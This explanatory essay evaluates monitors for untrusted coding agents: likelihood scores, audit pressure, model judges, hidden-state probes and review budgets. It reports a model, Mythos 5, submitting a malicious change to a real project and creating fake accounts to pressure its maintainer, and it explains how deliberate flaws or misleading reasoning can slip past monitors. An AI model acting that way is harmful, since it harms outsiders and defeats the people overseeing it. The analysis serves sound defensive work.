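If 374 of 1,000 working programs were insecure, as in the full collection, a second reading under audit pressure would flag about 120 of them and miss the other 254. It would also flag about 75 secure programs. If only 6% of the programs were insecure, the rate for Claude Opus 5, and the detection rates stayed the same, it would flag about 19 insecure programs and 113 secure ones. Only one flagged program in seven would then be insecure.

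The results are weak partly because scores from different tasks aren't comparable. On tasks where a program must verify a digital signature, the AUROC across tasks was 0.18 for audit pressure and 0.09 for the yes-or-no question, so insecure programs usually looked safer than secure ones from other tasks. On tasks that test for a resource limit that isn't in the prompt, the yes-or-no question had an AUROC of 0.16. Comparing programs for the same task avoids most of this problem, but a reviewer often has only one program per task.

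### Language models as judges

A user can also ask a strong model to review the code in words. Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol name the vulnerable lines in programs from 148 tasks. The model ranked a vulnerable statement first in 70% of insecure programs, compared with 54% for audit pressure on the same sample.

GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, seemed worse than audit pressure at choosing the secure program, at 68% against 77%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (63% to 74% for the judge and 69% to 83% for audit pressure). The task also put the judge at a disadvantage, because it listed lines without ranking them and two programs could easily tie, whereas audit pressure gives every program a precise score. Asking the judge directly which of the six programs was safest might have worked better.

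Small models are poor at auditing their own code. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scored its own programs by audit pressure, it chose a secure one 50% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 66% for choosing by its writing confidence. When the 32B auditor scored the same programs, the figure rose to 84%. Auditing its own code well doesn't require a very large model, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose a secure program from its own 76% of the time. But other models with 8 and 16 billion parameters did worse with self-audit than with their writing confidence.

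Mou and colleagues found that, among 20 models, those that were worse at classifying vulnerabilities also tended to write more of them. The models whose code most needs an audit are therefore likely to be a bad choice for auditing it.

Judges can also report flaws too readily. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Claude Code reviewed nine scripts and was told to list at most five vulnerabilities in each. It listed 45, so it reached the limit for every script. All nine may have had at least five real flaws, but the review included no secure scripts, so we can't tell whether Claude Code would ever have listed fewer.

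### Reading hidden states

The methods described so far use what a model writes or the probabilities it gives to text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its hidden states.

Wendlinger and colleagues found their direction for security by giving models a secure and an insecure version of the same code, labelled A and B. They added one letter as the answer and recorded the hidden state at that letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for secure and insecure answers separated clearly at layer 15 of 32, but not at an early or a late layer. The directions for Python, C++ and Java were similar, which suggests that they capture something more general than one language's dangerous functions. Insecure snippets also clustered by type of vulnerability, such as unsafe memory handling or missing input validation.

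Comparing two versions of a program is easier than judging one alone, so the clean separation probably overstates how well such a detector would work in practice. Wendlinger and colleagues mainly used the direction to steer models towards secure code as the models generate it, though they found steering towards insecure code easier.

Other detectors look for signs that a model knows it is misleading its user. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states from a large collection of honest and knowingly false statements, then applied the classifiers to agents instructed to pursue a hidden goal while doing ordinary computer work. The classifiers detected this sabotage somewhat better than language models that read only the agents' actions, and cost much less to run.

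They also worked on most of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, where earlier detectors had largely failed. On those models, the researchers did about as well with a simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The hidden states were more informative than this method for detecting sabotage by agents.

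A classifier that detects deliberate falsehoods should help little with honest mistakes, such as leaving the salt out of a password hash from habit. Hollinsworth and colleagues also caution that false alarms may be a problem in real use, where nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless.

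## What this means for monitors of untrusted coding agents

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Submitting the change went beyond the exercise, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused the change, and the investigation found no real-world harm.

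*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident using transcripts, the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. It does not use token probabilities, so we can't tell from this case whether a likelihood-based monitor would have flagged the malicious change as unusual. AISI noticed the problem because data was leaving its systems through Tor, an anonymity network. A person reading the code stopped the change.

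A likelihood-based monitor would score each change an agent submits and send the most suspicious ones to a person. It could use the agent's own probabilities, the probabilities a trusted model gives to the agent's code, or the ratio of the two. A trusted model is one that the operator has good reason to think is not working against them, often an older or weaker model. The table applies each design to four choices an agent might make, using invented probabilities. The two single-model designs flag a choice when its probability is below 0.10. The ratio design flags it when the agent's probability is at least 20 times the trusted model's, as in CleanGen.

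| Choice in the code | Agent | Trusted model | Agent's probability | Trusted model's probability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of twenty equally good variable names | 0.05 | 0.05 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Call to an attacker's server | 0.95 | 0.001 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Password hash without a salt | 0.98 | 0.70 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct call to a library function the trusted model hardly knows | 0.90 | 0.01 | Pass | Flag | Flag |

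### The agent's own probabilities

A monitor that uses the agent's probabilities flags code where the agent considered several options likely. Some of that code will contain ordinary bugs, but an agent that runs tests will already have fixed many of them. The remaining bugs include vulnerabilities, and Rahman and colleagues found that the confidence of the model that wrote the code was close to useless for detecting those.

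A deliberate flaw can be the agent's most probable output. If a model has already decided to turn away 18-year-olds, and the probability of `>` in the age check rises from 0.50 to 0.99, the line's generation uncertainty drops from 0.18 to about 0.05. A monitor that ranks changes by uncertainty then puts the line lower on the reviewer's list, even though the bug is the same.

Flagging code written with very high confidence instead would not solve this. That approach works for the single memorised string that ConfGuard looks for, but much routine code is just as predictable, and instructions to deceive had no consistent effect on token probabilities.

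Any threshold would also need rechecking whenever the vendor updates the agent, because further training can shift a model's overall confidence, as it did in the experiments by Asad and colleagues.

### A trusted model's probabilities

A trusted model can score code from any agent, and it doesn't share any goal or backdoor the agent may have. It would assign low probability to a call to an unknown server, or to dead code unrelated to the task. If it can read the rest of the project, it may also assign low probability to code that departs from the project's conventions, such as the buggy call in Netty. The same could be true of a change that opens a file directly when the rest of the project uses a safe helper function.

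It passes flaws that are common everywhere, such as the unsalted hash, and it may pass many missing checks.

Most of the monitor's flags will be false alarms, as they were when Ray and colleagues ranked human-written lines by how improbable they were under a language model. The problem may be worse with code from an agent. If the trusted model is weaker than the agent, it will assign a low probability to good code that it could not have written, and the monitor will tend to send reviewers the agent's most skilful work.

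The trusted model can do more if it reviews the code, through audit pressure or a plain yes-or-no question, instead of only predicting it.

### Comparing the two models

The ratio of the two probabilities flags the attacker's server but not the variable name. However, it is the best test of which of the two models wrote the code, and the operator already knows that the agent did. A high ratio marks code that the agent is much more likely to write than the trusted model is, whether the cause is a backdoor, a newer library or a preference for short functions.

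The effect of such differences doesn't average out. If $p_A$ is the agent's probability for a change $x$ and $p_T$ the trusted model's, the average log ratio over everything the agent writes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_A}\left[\ln \frac{p_A(x)}{p_T(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_A \,\|\, p_T) \ge 0$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two models have identical probabilities, so any difference in skill or style raises the average score. If harmless differences add 0.1 nats per token, they add 50 nats over a 500-token change, while the call to the attacker's server, with a ratio of 950, adds 6.9 nats.

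Testing each token separately avoids that build-up but can flag many sound changes, because each change contains many tokens. If one harmless token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, independently of the others, 39% of sound 500-token changes will contain at least one such token. Ordinary differences between models may also have caused many of CleanGen's false alarms.

A more useful ratio would compare the agent's probabilities when it is sabotaging the code with its probabilities when it is working honestly, but nobody has both sets for an agent they merely suspect. Audit pressure comes closer to this than a comparison of two models does, because it keeps the model fixed and changes only the instruction. However, its two instructions concern how a reader reviews code, not why the agent wrote it.

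### How many flawed changes would a reviewer find?

An AUROC tells an operator little until it is turned into a number of changes to read. Assume that the scores for flawed and sound changes follow bell curves of equal width. If $A$ is the AUROC, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of flawed changes the monitor catches is

$$D = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

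For $A = 0.61$ and $F = 0.05$, this is $\Phi(0.395 - 1.645)$, or about 11%. If an agent submits 10,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 495 false alarms among the 9,900 sound changes.

| AUROC | Source of the figure | Flawed changes caught | False alarms | Share of flagged changes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Writer's confidence, small agents' edits | 2 | 495 | 0.5% |
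| 0.50 | Guessing | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| 0.61 | Writer's confidence, all tasks | 11 | 495 | 2% |
| 0.72 | Audit pressure within one task | 21 | 495 | 4% |
| 0.95 | Hypothetical | 75 | 495 | 13% |

At an AUROC of 0.61, a person would read 506 of the 10,000 changes to find 11 of the 100 flawed ones. At ten minutes each, that would take 84 hours, and the other 89 flawed changes would still go through. Catching half of the flawed changes would mean reading about 3,500 changes, or about 2,100 at an AUROC of 0.72.

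The row for 0.72 is optimistic because that figure comes from comparing programs written for the same task, while a review queue mixes many tasks. Audit pressure reports a catch rate of 32% on single programs, at a false-alarm rate of 12%. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to catching about 17% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The figure of one flawed change in 100 was chosen for convenience, and the real rate could be much higher or lower. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which attacking an outsider might look like a way to succeed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Some models apparently recognised the challenges as tests of alignment, so their low rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The high rates may not carry over either, because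 the scenarios began with a record of failed attempts at a hacking task.

Harmful conduct can also be extremely rare in a large collection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents similar to three the company had already disclosed and a fourth it had found in August. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), far too many for people to read, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

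At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.61 would raise about 500 alarms for every 10,000 changes. If only one of those 10,000 changes were flawed, the monitor would have an 11% chance of flagging it. Anthropic's main repository reached 30,000 changes a day in September, and at that volume the same rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms a day.

### Flaws that somebody chose

The detection rates above are averages over flaws that models made by accident, and they may well overstate how often a monitor would catch deliberate ones. An agent that wants a flaw to survive review has a reason to prefer code that looks ordinary. Suppose a monitor catches 20% of one kind of accidental flaw and 2% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. Its average detection rate is 11%, but if an agent's deliberate flaws were all of the second kind, the monitor would catch only 2% of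 them.

It could also be too low. Some of the mistakes Tarun learned to make were clumsy, and a trusted model might assign a lower probability to a clumsy edit than to an unsalted hash. But one trained model's behavior wouldn't show how another would behave, and Cooney and colleagues' log-probability detector did far worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

Someone who reads a random 5% of changes will on average see 5% of the flaws of every kind, including those the monitor rates as normal. The monitor in the example catches a smaller share of the less detectable flaws, so an operator could reasonably keep part of the review budget for random picks. Those picks would also provide unbiased data on how many flaws the monitor misses.

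### A flaw is not proof of intent

Suppose two of the 100 flawed changes are sabotage and the other 98 are honest mistakes. A monitor that catches 11% of each kind will find about 11 flawed changes, and it has about a 20% chance of catching at least one of the two acts of sabotage. An operator who treated every confirmed flaw as sabotage would be wrong about 98% of the time.

Token probabilities can't distinguish honest mistakes from planted ones, because a high probability is consistent with both a bad habit and a plan. Telling them apart requires examining the agent's wider behaviour, and the Mythos 5 case shows how much work that takes even when the act itself is beyond dispute. During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether that explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside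 the exercise to the summary of earlier work from which the model was continuing, then let it carry on in a simulation.

With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which a human developer who uses an AI assistant would also have.

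Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task, though they say this is hard to establish. Anthropic similarly attributed the four incidents it investigated to biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. So a model may write even plainly malicious code without intending to harm its operator. An unsalted hash in a routine change, with no fake accounts and no suspicious reasoning, would be much weaker evidence of intent.

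The operator can reject the change without knowing the agent's intent. Intent matters afterward, when the operator decides whether to keep using the agent and whether to recheck the work it has already submitted.

### Where a likelihood-based monitor could help

The usual argument for these monitors is their low cost, but model reviewers are also inexpensive. Even audit pressure, which needs a separate reading of the code, takes only 20 to 35 minutes per 1,000 programs on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or three to six hours for 10,000. Rahman and colleagues paid $7.30 per 1,000 programs to have GPT-5.6 Sol name vulnerable lines, or $73 for 10,000. Real changes come with more surrounding code than benchmark programs and would cost more under both methods. Still, the saving in computation is small compared with 84 hours of a reviewer's time, so a method that wastes less of that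 time is worth more than one that saves a few dollars.

The score works better for ranking several attempts at one task, because this avoids the shifts in score between tasks. Rahman and colleagues prove that choosing the program with the best score yields a secure one with probability at least $A^b$, where $A$ is the AUROC within a task and $b$ is the number of insecure candidates. The proof assumes that at least one candidate is secure and that the scores are independent. With an AUROC of 0.72 and one insecure candidate, this lower bound is 72%. In practice, choosing by audit pressure yielded a secure program 86% of the time in such sets, and 73% of the time when there were two candidates, one secure and one insecure.

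It also chose a secure program in 19 of 25 sets written by the two small agents, where random picks would have been secure about 14 times. An operator could have an agent attempt each sensitive task several times and keep the version with the lowest audit pressure, without human review. This fails when every attempt has the same flaw, which is common for accidental vulnerabilities and may be just as common for deliberate ones.

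Combining methods can help too, as adding static analysers to audit pressure did, but it matters how an operator combines them. Suppose an operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% and uses a monitor with an AUROC of 0.72 to choose the most suspicious changes for a model reviewer. The reviewer would see 49 of the 100 flawed changes and could not find the other 51, however good it was. A model can review all 10,000 changes for a modest sum, so it makes more sense to let it do so and use the probabilities as further evidence when deciding what a person should read.

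Anthropic's search shows the danger of filtering transcripts before scanning them. Its original scan covered about 141,000 transcripts that an automated agent had selected because Claude might have had internet access in them. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and the fourth incident was in that set.

### What an operator can measure in late 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every token probability. For a commercial agent, access depends on the vendor and sometimes on the model. Bouchard and colleagues obtained probabilities from OpenAI and Google models, but by 2023 Copilot had stopped displaying its scores. Results for the newest commercial models are scarce.

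A trusted model has to score text that it didn't write, and a vendor that reports probabilities for a model's own output may not offer this. If an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, the agent's token may not be among them. The operator then knows only that the trusted model gave it a probability no higher than the twentieth token's. That limit can still be enough to compare the two models. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001 and the agent gave its own token 0.95, the agent's probability is at least 950 times the trusted model's.

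Two models may also split the same text into different tokens. One might write `bcrypt`, the name of a secure password function, as a single token with a probability of 0.30, while another writes `bc` with a probability of 0.32 and then `rypt` with 0.99. Comparing 0.30 with 0.99 would be meaningless, so the operator has to multiply the second model's probabilities up to the next point where both models finish a token, which gives 0.32 for the whole name. Comparing whole lines is simpler, but a single suspicious token then has less effect on the result.

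Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with. AISI had the full reasoning of every model it studied, but a vendor may give ordinary customers only a summary or nothing. Suppose an agent reasons at length and decides to use a particular helper function. It then writes the function's name with near certainty, while a trusted model without access to the reasoning may give the name a probability of 0.04. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 25, so a harmless choice triggers an alarm. Showing the trusted model the reasoning removes this false alarm, but it can also remove a real one. If the reasoning contains a plan to write `>` in place of `>=`, a trusted model that has read the plan will give `>` a high probability. A monitor that interprets the reasoning would do better here than one that only measures how improbable the code is.

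AI companies describe monitors that read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2026, IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine its internal agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and to send suspicious cases to people. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system started with probes that read a model's hidden states, followed by a model that reviewed the agent's behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Token probabilities could be an extra input to such a system.

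An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look acceptable. Audit pressure gives some protection against this because the auditor sees the code without its comments and never reads the agent's arguments. It is unknown whether this would have helped with Mythos 5.
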